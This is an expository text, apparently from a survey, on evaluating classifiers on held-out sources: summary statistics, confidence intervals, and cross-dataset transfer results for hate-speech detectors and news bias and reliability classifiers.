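A developer who tests on several held-out sources has to decide how to combine the scores. Fomin trained two classifiers to detect malicious prompts, holding out each of 17 datasets in turn. The table summarises each classifier's scores from these tests in four ways.

| Summary | Logistic regression | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy, each dataset counted equally | 80.6% | 79.7% |
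| Mean accuracy, weighted by number of prompts | 81.8% | 80.1% |
| Accuracy on the worst dataset | 42.8% | 44.8% |
| Pooled AUC | 0.912 | 0.841 |

The equal-weight mean, converted from accuracy to error, estimates R_new. The size-weighted mean makes sense only if dataset sizes reflect future traffic, which they rarely do in research datasets.

The worst score matters if failure on any one source would be a serious problem, but chance affects it more than the mean. Koh and colleagues tested a sentiment classifier on Yelp reviewers who were not in the training data, with 25 reviews from each. Its accuracy averaged 71.5%, but was only 56.0% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. If the classifier had been equally accurate for every reviewer, chance alone would have put the 10th percentile at 60.1%, so about 11 of the 15.5 points between the average and the 10th percentile don't reflect differences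 between reviewers. The worst score also tends to fall as a developer tests on more sources, even if the classifier stays the same.

Pooled AUC is a single AUC calculated on the predictions from all the held-out sources together. It therefore also compares abusive comments on one forum with acceptable comments on another, which can hide good ranking within each forum. Suppose a classifier gives abusive comments a score of 0.4 and acceptable ones 0.2 on the parenting forum, but 0.9 and 0.6 on the gaming forum. The AUC is 1 on each forum separately. With equal numbers of all four kinds, the pooled AUC is 0.75, because the abusive parenting comments score below the acceptable gaming ones. In leave-one-source-out tests, each source's scores also come from a different classifier, which makes them even less comparable across sources.

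A low pooled AUC may still be a useful warning for an operator who wants to use one threshold everywhere. In the example, no threshold separates abusive from acceptable comments on both forums. Across Fomin's datasets, the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Using the default of 0.5 instead lowered F1 by 17 points on one dataset and by less than 1 on two others. The 17-point loss is less alarming than it looks, because 95% of that dataset is malicious and flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.98. A loss of 8 points on a dataset that is 37% malicious is better evidence that the threshold did not transfer.

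It is therefore best to report AUC for each source alongside a score at one threshold, chosen on the validation sources. If only the threshold score falls, adjusting the threshold may be enough. If AUC falls too, the classifier is worse at separating the classes on that source.

Scores at a fixed threshold, such as F1, also vary more between test sets than threshold-free scores such as AUC. In *Beyond the Fold*, Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026) repeatedly reassigned the people in a collection of facial videos to training and test sets, each time retraining a model to detect 12 facial movements. The 95% margin averaged ±0.065 for F1 and ±0.034 for AUC. They note that the published systems they compare differ by only 0.041 in average F1, so the ranking of those systems may not be reliable. However, the F1 margin is too wide for that comparison because it applies to one movement in one test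 fold, while the published scores are averaged over all the movements and folds.

### The number of sources limits precision

Suppose a developer tests on K sources with n texts each. If the classifier's accuracy varies between sources with variance σ_b², and individual texts within a source have variance σ_w², the variance of the mean accuracy is

Var = σ_b² / K + σ_w² / (Kn)

The standard error of the average accuracy across sources is √(σ_b²/k + σ_w²/(kn)), where k is the number of sources, n is the number of texts from each, σ_b is the standard deviation of accuracy between sources, and σ_w is the standard deviation of per-text scores within a source. More texts per source shrink only the second term. Suppose the sources are forums, σ_b is 10 points, and σ_w is 40 points, which is typical for an accuracy of about 80%. With 2,000 comments from each of five forums, the standard error is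 √(100/5 + 1,600/10,000) = 4.5 points. With 100 comments from each of 20 forums, it is √(100/20 + 1,600/2,000) = 2.4 points. The second test is almost twice as precise, although it uses a fifth as many comments.

Fomin's 17 accuracies for logistic regression range from 42.8% to 99.6%, with a mean of 80.6% and a standard deviation of 16.4 points. The standard error of the mean is 16.4 / √17 = 4.0 points. For 17 sources, a 95% interval extends 2.12 standard errors either side of the mean, from about 72% to 89%.

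Treating all 105,034 prompts as independent gives a standard error of only 0.12 points for the size-weighted accuracy, and an interval from 81.6% to 82.0%. Fomin's reported interval for the pooled AUC of 0.912 is similarly narrow, from 0.911 to 0.915. These intervals describe how much the score would change with new prompts from the same 17 datasets, but not with a new dataset, which is what the test was meant to represent.

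Almost all of the uncertainty about a new dataset comes from differences between datasets. With unlimited prompts from each of the 17, the standard error would still be about 4.0 points, and halving it would take about 68 datasets. The survey statistician Leslie Kish described this loss of precision with a design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as

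DEFF = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

where ρ is the correlation between results from the same source and n̄ is the average number of texts per source. Here ρ is about 0.17 and n̄ is 6,178, so the design effect is about 1,060. Dividing 105,034 by this leaves about 100. For estimating the mean accuracy on new datasets, the whole collection is worth roughly as much as 100 prompts that each came from a different dataset.

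The interval from 72% to 89% is for the average accuracy over many new datasets, and the accuracy on any single one could fall well outside it. If the next dataset is drawn from the same population as the 17, there is a 1 in 18 chance that its accuracy will be lower than on all of them. An accuracy of 50% would therefore not be too surprising to an operator.

This calculation treats the datasets as a random sample of sources, but researchers chose them because they were public. Several contain similar attacks, so there may be fewer than 17 independent sources. The 17 classifiers also share most of their training data, so their errors are related. The calculation averages different quantities, because accuracy on a purely malicious dataset is recall, while accuracy on a purely harmless one is the share of prompts the classifier let through. Recall on the malicious datasets averages 73%, with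 an interval from 51% to 95%. On the harmless datasets, the classifier wrongly flags an average of 6.5% of prompts. These two figures are more useful to an operator than the overall accuracy of 80.6%.

### Intervals with few sources

Measures such as macro-F1 and AUC have no simple formula for the standard error, so a developer can estimate their uncertainty by resampling whole sources. With K sources, the developer draws K at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, then recalculates the measure from all the texts in the drawn sources. After several thousand repetitions, the range containing the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. Drawing individual texts instead would repeat the mistake of treating them as independent.

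With very few sources, this interval is much too narrow. In the opening example, the error rates on the three held-out forums were 20%, 24% and 31%. One resample in 27 (3.7%) consists entirely of the 20% forum, and the same share consists entirely of the 31% forum. Both shares exceed 2.5%, so the 95% interval runs from 20% to 31%. A t-interval gives a more realistic range of 11% to 39%, because it allows for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only three forums.

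A related method calculates clustered standard errors, which correct for errors that occur together within a group. Miller applied it to a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The method needs at least about 50 groups, according to econometric work cited in *GYROval*. It therefore suits held-out authors, who may number in the hundreds, better than held-out platforms, since few text collections have 50 platforms.

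Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found in simulations that the usual intervals were too narrow for small test sets, with or without the correction for clusters. Even with 100 independent questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, the usual interval shrinks to a single point, as if no mistake were possible. The same can easily happen to the interval for recall on a small source.

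Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model for grouped questions. It assumes an overall accuracy, draws each group's accuracy from a distribution around it, and then draws the individual answers. This matches drawing a source from μ and then texts from that source. The model can handle sources of unequal size and keeps accuracies between 0% and 100%. With three forums, however, the result will depend heavily on the developer's prior assumption about how much forums differ.

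### Choosing sources and using them again

If a team picked three of Fomin's 17 datasets at random, the mean of the three would typically differ from the mean of all 17 by about 9 points. Choosing the test sources after seeing the scores would make the error much larger, so the team should choose them in advance or hold out each source in turn.

Evaluators should also decide beforehand whether to hold out related sources together. In Fomin's tests, overall accuracy fell by another 2.6 points when he held out whole categories of attack instead of single datasets, but accuracy on one set of malicious emails rose by 9.9 points when related datasets were also left out of training.

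A single source can determine which classifier has the higher mean accuracy. In the table of summaries, logistic regression leads the neural network by 0.9 points on average, although the neural network is more accurate on 11 of the 17 datasets and ties on two. The lead comes from the same set of malicious emails, on which logistic regression is 25.6 points better. Without that set, the neural network would be 0.7 points ahead. The standard error of the difference is 1.8 points when calculated from the differences on each dataset, and 6.2 when the pairing is ignored. Both exceed the 0.9-point lead, so the tests do not show which classifier would do better on new datasets.

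Each time a developer uses the held-out sources to choose between versions, the test loses some of its value. Suppose 20 versions are equally good and the difference between any two has a standard error of 1.8 points. The highest-scoring one will appear about 2.4 points better than it is. Adding more texts from the same sources does not solve this, because the developer may have picked the version that happens to suit those sources.

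Separate validation sources avoid this. Koh and colleagues consider them especially important for datasets with few test sources, such as their tumour dataset, which has only one test hospital. A firm that plans several releases could reserve a few sources and use a fresh one for each major decision. Public benchmarks are harder to protect, since hundreds of teams may test on the same sources and publish only their best results.

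### Models that tie at home

Choosing between versions of a classifier by their in-distribution scores avoids using up the test sources, but these scores may be too similar to help. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained BERT 100 times on the same natural language inference data, changing only the random elements of training. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on in-distribution data. Their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, where the model had to decide, for example, whether "the judge thanked the actor" implies "the actor thanked the judge".

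D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named this problem underspecification in another 2020 paper. The training data allow many solutions that do equally well in-distribution, and which one training produces depends on chance. The swapped sentences are an extreme case, because McCoy and colleagues had designed their test to catch models that rely on shared words. The problem is milder in real comments. When Koh and colleagues retrained their toxicity classifier with different random seeds, the standard deviation was 0.1 points for average accuracy and 3.6 points for accuracy on the demographic group where the classifier did worst.

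Newer and larger models can tie in the same way. Fomin's detectors for four language models had AUCs between 0.996 and 0.999 in random cross-validation, and between 0.829 and 0.920 on held-out datasets. The detector with the lowest cross-validation score came second on the held-out datasets, 0.083 ahead of one that had beaten it in cross-validation. Developers should therefore train each candidate with several random seeds and report how much the held-out scores vary. If they vary a lot, a single good result may come from a lucky training run, and retraining the classifier before release could give a lower score.

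## Hate-speech and abuse detectors on new datasets, platforms and communities

Abuse detectors transfer best between broad samples of posts in which most of the abuse is explicit. They do much worse if their training data come from searches for particular topics, or if abuse in the new source relies on sarcasm and stereotypes. A detector trained on one dataset may work fairly well on a second, even though a detector trained on the second fails on the first. Most of the evidence comes from holding out entire datasets, which can change the platform, topics, labelling rules and share of abuse all at once.

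### Six datasets tested on each other

In 2019, Wiegand and colleagues trained FastText on each of their six datasets and tested it on the other five, after merging all kinds of abuse into one class. The table gives macro-F1 in percent. Scores in italics come from random cross-validation within a single dataset.

| Training data | Wikipedia | Founta | Razavi | Warner | Waseem and Hovy | TRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
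| Wikipedia | *88* | 86 | 76 | 64 | 60 | 62 |
| Founta | 85 | *87* | 70 | 66 | 65 | 61 |
| Razavi | 72 | 73 | *83* | 60 | 62 | 61 |
| Warner | 55 | 56 | 49 | *72* | 62 | 53 |
| Waseem and Hovy | 61 | 61 | 53 | 62 | *80* | 55 |
| TRAC | 69 | 66 | 63 | 56 | 59 | *70* |

The Wikipedia, Founta and Razavi datasets began as random samples, to which their creators added posts that were likely to be abusive. Between 65% and 77% of the abusive posts in these datasets contain an openly abusive word. The other three datasets are targeted samples, whose creators largely determined the topics, for example through search terms. Between 33% and 51% of their abusive posts contain an openly abusive word. The averages below compare the two groups.

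| Training data | Test data | Mean macro-F1 | Observed drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Another broad dataset | 77 | 9 | 9 |
| Broad | Targeted | 62 | 24 | 12 |
| Targeted | Broad | 59 | 15 | 27 |
| Targeted | Another targeted dataset | 58 | 16 | 16 |

Broad data transfer better than targeted data when measured by the target drop, which compares a detector with one trained on the test dataset itself. Detectors trained on targeted data score 27 points lower than the one trained on the test dataset when tested on broad data, while detectors trained on broad data score 12 points lower when tested on targeted data. The 12-point gap is probably overstated, since recognising a few prolific authors inflates the cross-validation score on the Waseem and Hovy tweets. The observed drop, which compares a detector's score on new data with its score on its own dataset, makes targeted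 data seem to transfer better, with a loss of 15 points instead of 24. This is misleading because the broad datasets are easier to classify.

The amount of training data does not explain the pattern. Detectors trained on Razavi's 1,525 posts averaged 66 on the other datasets, while those trained on Waseem and Hovy, which has ten times as many posts, averaged 58. The platform does not explain it either. The Waseem and Hovy dataset and the Founta dataset both consist of tweets, yet detectors trained on one and tested on the other scored 61 and 65, compared with 85 and 86 between Founta's tweets and Wikipedia's comments. However, the evidence on platform is mixed. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020), a survey of the field, cites a 2019 comparison in which the origin of the texts mattered more than the sampling method.

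The effect of sampling is harder to separate from that of explicit abuse, because the three broad datasets also have the most explicit abuse. TRAC, a set of Facebook posts, has the least explicit abuse of all six datasets, but detectors trained on it did better on all three broad datasets than detectors trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets. The share of explicit abuse therefore can't be the only factor. A developer who used cross-validation to choose between these two training sets would have picked the worse one for the broad datasets, because Waseem and Hovy scored 10 points higher than TRAC in cross-validation.

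### Asymmetry between Twitter datasets

Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, kept the platform and language constant. They trained a BERT detector on each of four sets of English tweets, with the labels again reduced to two classes, and tested each detector on all four sets. The scores are macro-F1 in percent.

| Training data | Share abusive | Waseem and Hovy | Davidson | Founta | OLID |
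|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 26% | *88* | 53 | 58 | 60 |
| Davidson | 77% | 69 | *94* | 92 | 68 |
| Founta | 32% | 60 | 76 | *93* | 74 |
| OLID | 33% | 63 | 73 | 92 | *77* |

A detector trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets scored 41 points less on the Davidson dataset than one trained on that dataset. A detector trained on Davidson scored 18 points less on the Waseem and Hovy tweets than one trained on them. Different base rates could explain some of this asymmetry, but the error rates, which can be calculated from the published accuracy and macro-F1, also differ. The Waseem and Hovy detector caught about 53% of the abusive Davidson tweets and wrongly flagged 34% of the others. The Davidson detector caught a similar share of the abusive Waseem and Hovy tweets, about 50%, but wrongly flagged only 13% of the others, so it separated the classes much better.

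Swamy and colleagues conclude that datasets with a larger share of abuse produce detectors that generalise better. Their evidence is weak because it depends on one dataset, Davidson. The other three have similar shares of abuse. Training on Davidson gave the best transfer to the Waseem and Hovy tweets, but it was no better than training on OLID when tested on Founta. When tested on OLID, it was 6 points worse than training on Founta. The good result on the Waseem and Hovy tweets could also be due to shared subject matter. Only 17 racist tweets from that dataset were still available at the time of the experiment, so the test was almost entirely about sexism.

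Detectors trained on either Davidson or OLID do well on the Founta tweets. Swamy and colleagues suggest that Founta and OLID share a lot of content, and they found about 6,600 matches when they searched Founta for the terms used to collect OLID. Those matches are only 7% of Founta, so explicit language is a more likely reason for the good results. The OLID detector flagged 97% of the tweets that Founta's annotators called abusive and 78% of those they called hateful, but only 43% of the sexist tweets in the Waseem and Hovy data.

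Transfer also depends on the type of label. Yin and Zubiaga (2021) reviewed cross-dataset experiments in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*. They report that two studies, by Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko and by Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021), found the best transfer for general labels such as "toxic", "offensive" and "abusive", and worse transfer for hate speech. One reason is that annotators agree more readily on what is offensive than on what is hateful. Another is that offensive posts can often be recognised by their swear words, which are much the same everywhere.

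Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner also looked for properties that predict transfer, and found that the most important were the type of model, its score on its own dataset and the kind of abuse it had to detect. A good score on its own dataset may be necessary for transfer but is not sufficient, as the Waseem and Hovy tweets show. Yin and Zubiaga conclude that BERT and its variants usually lost less performance on new datasets than earlier neural networks, one of which had dropped by more than 30 points in a 2018 test. But simpler models sometimes beat BERT on a new dataset, and few studies had compared models on the same data.

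### Training on many datasets

Combining datasets should help if each covers only some kinds of abuse. Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, tested this using only the English tweets from 13 datasets. Their best language model had a mean macro-F1 of 70.7 over 12 test sets after training on all the data, compared with 61.0 for the best single training set. Training on a mixture no larger than that single set gave 64.0, so variety helped even without more data.

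These averages do not measure transfer to an unseen dataset, because the combined training data include tweets from all 12 test datasets. The hardest test dataset covers prejudice against East Asians during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the best single-dataset detectors scored no more than 20 on it. Combined training raised this to between 49 and 68, depending on the language model. But 97% of its tweets are hateful, so flagging every tweet would score 49. A detector trained on tweets from this dataset could do well by treating any mention of China and the virus as hateful.

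Antypas and Camacho-Collados also collected a small independent test set of tweets posted on International Women's Day and on a day against homophobia in 2022. All five of their models did better on it after training on a small mixture than on the full collection. The difference was largest for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, which scored 78.3 after training on 1,146 tweets and 56.2 after training on 58,213. Half the tweets in the small mixtures were hateful, compared with 29% in the full collection, and this higher share may have made the models more likely to flag tweets as hateful. The result is fragile, though, because the test set contains only 20 hateful tweets, so missing one lowers recall by 5 points.

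Models can also transfer poorly between datasets about the same kind of abuse. One of the models, trained on a dataset of sexist tweets, scored 87 on that dataset but only 52 on another that is also mostly about sexism. The first dataset combines tweets found by searching for the phrase "call me sexist, but" with older tweets that its creators relabelled. The second contains tweets labelled by feminist and anti-racism activists. The drop could therefore come from differences in wording, labelling or both.

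### Holding out only the topic

Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz (2022), in *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, removed most of these complications. They collected 100,000 tweets in English and 100,000 in Turkish, each set split evenly across five topics: religion, gender, race, politics and sport. One pool of annotators labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or normal under the same guidelines. The researchers then trained a detector on each topic and tested it on the other four. Few users can have appeared in both training and test data, since the average user contributed only 1.2 English or 1.4 Turkish tweets.

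They report results as a recovery ratio, S_AB / S_BB, the score of a detector trained on another topic divided by the score of one trained on the test topic. The ratio averaged 96% in English and 92% in Turkish. The English figure corresponds to a target drop of about 3 points, much smaller than most of the drops between datasets.

This is good evidence that an unfamiliar topic alone need not cause a large drop, but the recovery ratio understates the loss. The researchers used weighted F1, which counts each class in proportion to its size, and 66% of the English tweets are normal. A program that labelled every tweet normal would have a recovery ratio of about 64%, so the missing 4% is about a tenth of what a trained detector gains over that program. Only 7% of the English tweets are hateful, so a serious loss on that class would barely affect the overall score.

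Toraman and colleagues conclude that sport generalises worst to other topics. In English this is mostly due to their measure, which expresses the observed drop in relative terms. Detectors trained on sport score highest on their own topic, so their scores on other topics look like large drops. Their recovery ratio averages 94%, compared with 95% for politics. In Turkish, sport is the worst training topic on both measures, which may reflect slang peculiar to sports fans. Gender is the best training topic in English, with an average recovery of 99%, but it is the hardest topic for detectors trained on the others, which recover 91%. Transfer can therefore be asymmetric even when the platform, annotators and definitions are the same.

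Two existing detectors did worse on the same English tweets than BERT did after training on the new tweets. HateXplain, trained on posts from Twitter and the social network Gab, scored 0.77, compared with 0.82 for BERT. On a two-class version of the task, HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to posts from banned Reddit communities, scored 0.49, compared with 0.86 for the newly trained BERT. Calling every tweet normal would have scored 0.52, so HateBERT's result is probably due more to mismatched labels or thresholds than to unfamiliar language.

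### New platforms

Tests that isolate the platform are rarer, partly because so much of the data comes from one platform. Shahi and Majchrzak (2025), in *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity*, reviewed 140 publications and found that Twitter was the main source and English by far the most common language. Such a test requires texts from several platforms, labelled under the same scheme. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus is suitable because annotators rated all 39,565 of its comments, from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, on the same ten attributes. However, Antypas and Camacho-Collados used only its tweets, so their results on this corpus don't show how well detectors work on new platforms.

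Ren, Zhao and Wang (2026) compare platforms under one labelling scheme in *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining*. They trained a Chinese version of RoBERTa on COLD, a dataset of 37,480 comments from the microblogging site Weibo and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. They then labelled 500 comments from each of four platforms as normal, explicitly offensive or implicitly offensive. The platforms were Weibo, Zhihu, Tieba (a collection of discussion forums) and Xiaohongshu (a lifestyle and shopping network). The last column of the table averages recall over the two classes, so guessing would score 50%.

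| Test data | F1 | Offensive comments caught | Normal comments flagged | Implicit share of offensive comments | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | 0.79 | 88% | 23% | not labelled | 83% |
| Zhihu | 0.56 | 53% | 31% | 62% | 61% |
| Tieba | 0.55 | 49% | 31% | 51% | 59% |
| Weibo | 0.43 | 34% | 11% | 51% | 61% |
| Xiaohongshu | 0.22 | 14% | 9% | 86% | 53% |

Scores fall sharply from COLD to all four platforms, including the two that supplied COLD's comments. New data can therefore differ from older data even when both come from the same platform. Ren and colleagues suggest that the new Weibo comments differ from COLD's in date, topic and preparation. The labels may also differ, because the comments from the four platforms share a labelling scheme that COLD does not use.

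Ren and colleagues link the low scores on Weibo and Xiaohongshu to their distance from COLD. These two platforms have the highest proxy A-distances, at 1.67 and 1.69, while Zhihu has the lowest, at 0.96. But the detector separates the classes equally well on Weibo and Zhihu, with an average recall of 61% on both. Its F1 is lower on Weibo mainly because it flags fewer comments of either class there, and a different threshold might remove much of that gap. On Xiaohongshu, however, the detector is barely better than guessing, and it missed at least 120 of the 144 implicitly offensive comments.

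The researchers' collection method also varied by platform. They gathered the Weibo and Xiaohongshu comments from trending topics, but took the Tieba and Zhihu texts from an existing dataset of toxic language. This difference could explain why the detector flagged 31% of normal comments on both Tieba and Zhihu, but only about 10% on the other two platforms.

Annotators agreed on 92.5% of the comments from Zhihu but only 62.5% of those from Tieba. The detector's accuracy was only slightly higher on Zhihu (62%) than on Tieba (59%), which suggests that disagreement between annotators was not the main cause of the drop. Ren and colleagues also rechecked 192 comments on which the detector and the labels disagreed. The detector was wrong in 59% of them and the label in 18%, while the rest were borderline. The detector disagreed with the labels on 36% of all comments, so if the sample is representative,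 wrong labels account for about 6 or 7 of those 36 percentage points.

### New communities

A platform may host thousands of communities with their own rules. Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, studied comments that Reddit moderators had removed and identified norms shared across most of Reddit, norms shared by groups of communities, and norms specific to a single community. A detector trained on other communities may learn the widely shared norms, but not a rule specific to one forum, such as a ban on jokes.

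In *MoMoE*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025) used the removal data from that study to test detectors on unseen communities. They trained on 8,000 comments from each of seven subreddits, including r/science, r/politics and r/anime, and tested on 30 others. All the comments date from the same nine months, so changes over time have little effect on the results.

| Detector | F1 on 30 unseen subreddits |
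|---|---|
| Seven community detectors that vote | 0.72 |
| One detector trained on all seven communities | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o mini, without training | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, without training | 0.52 |
| Detoxify, a toxicity classifier | 0.38 |

For comparison, detectors trained on a single subreddit averaged 0.76 on new comments from the same subreddit. Harder comments may account for part of the observed drop. The records have no author field, so people who comment in several communities may appear in both training and test data, which could make the transfer look better than it is.

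Detoxify scored low because moderators also remove spam, off-topic comments and low-effort jokes, many of which aren't toxic. The same mismatch may affect the two language models, both from 2024, because their scores depend heavily on the community. GPT-4o scored 0.75 on r/changemyview, a debating forum, but 0.33 on r/anime. The test measures how well the models predict the decisions of particular moderators, which may be inconsistent even within one community.

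Even the best score, 0.72, is hard to interpret. Goyal and colleagues call their measure micro-F1, but some untrained models scored as low as 0.08 on it, so it is probably F1 for the removed comments. If removed comments made up half of the test set, a detector that flagged every comment would score 0.67, only slightly lower than the best model. A forum would therefore need to see precision and recall separately before using such a detector.

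The variation between communities is more informative. One version of the voting system scored from 0.45 on r/hillaryclinton to 0.78 on r/Overwatch, a forum about a video game. Goyal and colleagues also trained detectors for five types of rule violation, such as incivility and spam, rather than for individual communities. These detectors had a narrower range of scores, from 0.58 to 0.69. They averaged 0.64, below the 0.67 of the best comparable community-based version, but someone running a forum that the detectors were not trained on might still prefer them because their worst score was much higher.

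Communities can also judge the same words differently. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) describes a model that learns from one community's moderation decisions and then gives any word or phrase a removal score. The researchers trained one such model per subreddit, compared the scores, and found that communities tolerate similar content to different degrees. A detector would need the comment's community, or that community's rules, as input to match the decisions of two communities that disagree in this way.

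### African-American English and false positives

A detector can flag too many posts, rather than too few, when it is used on a new group of authors. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained logistic regression detectors on five Twitter datasets, including the one Davidson published in 2017. They then ran the detectors on two collections of tweets from the United States. Earlier researchers had used census data on the places where people tweeted to learn which words are typical of different groups. The "black-aligned" collection has 1.1 million tweets by users whose language closely matched that of black neighbourhoods, and the "white-aligned" collection has 14.5 million by users whose language matched that of white neighbourhoods.

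| Training data and label | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, hateful or offensive | 22.2% | 8.4% | 2.6 |
| Founta, hateful or abusive | 28.9% | 14.1% | 2.0 |
| Waseem (2016), sexist | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Waseem and Hovy, sexist | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Golbeck, harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |

Nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse, so the table gives flag rates, not false positive rates. The black-aligned tweets could contain more abuse, but Founta and colleagues estimate that at most 3% of tweets are abusive. If that holds for both collections, at least about 26 of the 29 flags per 100 black-aligned tweets were wrong, and at least about 11 of the 14 per 100 white-aligned tweets.

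Davidson and colleagues checked whether particular words caused the difference. A form of a racial slur that many African-Americans use in a friendly way appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. The Davidson and Founta detectors flagged over 99% of tweets containing this word in both groups, and the groups differed only in which label those tweets received. A common insult for women appeared in 1.7% of black-aligned tweets and 0.5% of white-aligned ones. Together, the two words can account for only about 3 points of the 14- or 15-point gap between the groups in the first two rows of the table. The rest must come from other features of the language, including other words that annotators tend to consider offensive.

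Unfamiliar language does not fully explain the problem, because the Davidson dataset contains a large amount of African-American English. Its creators searched for words from a hate-speech lexicon that are common in that dialect. Swamy and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis that found 2,161 tweets in African-American English containing the slur that annotators had marked as hateful or offensive, although the writers used it informally among themselves. Training on more data labelled this way would make the problem worse.

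Holding out a source doesn't reveal such errors if the test labels contain them too. Even if researchers kept all African-American English out of training, they could still score a flag on a friendly tweet as correct because the original annotators had called it offensive. To measure the false positives, they would need tweets in the dialect relabelled by people who know how its speakers use these words.

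## News, reviews and other texts: where the gap is large and where it is small

Outside abuse detection, classifiers' loss of performance on new sources ranges from none, when predicting star ratings by new Yelp reviewers, to almost total, when predicting the politics of articles from new publishers. The gap is often large when all of a source's texts have the same label, because a classifier can then score well on a random split by recognising the source. It is usually smaller when labels vary within each source and the training data cover many sources. Some large gaps have other causes, such as differences in how datasets define the same label.

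### News labels that follow the publisher

Most large news datasets label publishers and then give every article its publisher's label. Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid this in *We Can Detect Your Bias*. They collected 34,737 articles from 73 outlets. The website AllSides had rated each article individually as left, centre or right. AllSides selects coverage of each topic from all three sides, so an article's topic is a weak predictor of its label. Despite the individual ratings, only 3.1% of the articles had a different label from their outlet.

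Baly and colleagues set aside 100 articles from each of 12 outlets as a test set. They trained each model twice, once with the other 5,470 articles from those outlets available and once without them. Before training, they deleted author and outlet names from the texts. The table gives macro-F1 in percent on those 1,200 test articles.

| Model | Test outlets in training | Test outlets excluded |
|---|---|---|
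| LSTM (an older type of neural network) | 65.5 | 31.5 |
| BERT | 80.2 | 35.5 |
| Always the most common label | 19.6 | 19.6 |

The test articles are the same in both columns, so the drop can't be due to harder articles. The training set that included the test outlets was 17% larger, but that probably explains little of the 45-point difference.

BERT's accuracy on the excluded outlets was 36.8%, lower than the 41.7% from always choosing the most common label. Its average error was 0.90 steps on the left-to-right scale, which implies that it placed about 27% of the articles at the opposite end from their true label. It may have matched each new outlet to a training outlet with a similar style but different politics.

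In a separate test, BERT named the outlet of an article correctly 80% of the time, out of 73 possibilities. Suppose a classifier recognises the source of a share a of the texts, and a share c of the texts have their source's usual label. If the two are independent, recognising sources gives an accuracy of at least

a × c

Here the product is 0.80 × 0.97, or 78%, close to the 79.8% that BERT achieved when the test outlets were in the training data. The match may be partly luck, because BERT was worse at naming small outlets and the test set contains equal numbers from each of the 12 outlets. As with authors, recognising the outlet helps only because the mix of labels differs between outlets.

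Another of their experiments suggests that the label depends largely on the outlet. A classifier given only the profiles of each outlet's Twitter followers correctly labelled 62.7% of the articles from excluded outlets.

### Shuffling the publishers' labels

*Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) studied a 2018 collection in which every article is labelled "reliable" or "unreliable" based solely on its site's rating by Media Bias/Fact Check. An accurate *Daily Mail* report of a lawsuit therefore counts as unreliable, because the site has a low rating.

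Zhou and colleagues tested how much a model could gain by recognising sites. They shuffled the ratings among the sites, so all articles from one site still shared a label, but the label was random. The table gives accuracy in percent, and random guessing would score 50.

| Model and input | Random split, real labels | Random split, shuffled labels | Unseen sites, real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, title | 77 | 66 | 67 |
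| RoBERTa, title | 85 | 74 | 70 |
| RoBERTa, title and article | 97 | 95 | 80 |

Given the full article, RoBERTa learned meaningless labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97% on a random split is no evidence that it can distinguish reliable news from unreliable news. The 80% on unseen sites is better evidence, but it is an average over five random divisions of the sites, with results ranging from under 60% to over 90% and a standard deviation of 12 points.

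Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy was higher on new sites that resembled training sites with the same label. This is plausible, but they measured resemblance with RoBERTa's own representation of the articles, so a site that RoBERTa misclassified would tend to look close to sites with the wrong label anyway. Zhou and colleagues also tested the models on articles from each month of 2019 and found no clear decline in accuracy over the year, so time mattered much less than the change of site.

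In both studies, the stronger model's score dropped more on unseen sources. RoBERTa with the full article dropped by 17 points and logistic regression by 10 in one study, and BERT dropped by 45 and the LSTM by 34 in the other. The stronger model still scored higher on unseen sources each time, so choosing the model with the smaller drop would have meant choosing the worse one.

### A comparison of four news splits

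Faye, Icard and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*, examined which differences between outlets matter. They split 4,223 English articles, mostly about the war in Ukraine, in four ways. One split was random, one held out whole sources, and the other two separated mainstream outlets, one by political leaning and one by credibility. The table gives accuracy in percent for a classifier that used only the text and for one that also used the article's genre, topic and persuasion techniques.

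| Classifier | Random | Sources | Political leaning | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 79.5 | 20.5 | 79.5 | 20.5 |
| Text and added features | 78.1 | 79.5 | 69.9 | 79.5 |

The text-only classifier's accuracy scores in Faye and colleagues' study are exactly what a program would get by calling every article propaganda (79.5%) or every article mainstream (20.5%), and its F1 scores of 88.5% and 0% fit this too. The classifier therefore seems to have learned nothing useful from the text, even on the random split. Faye and colleagues conclude that the added features make the classifier more robust, but those features never raised accuracy above what calling every article propaganda would achieve.

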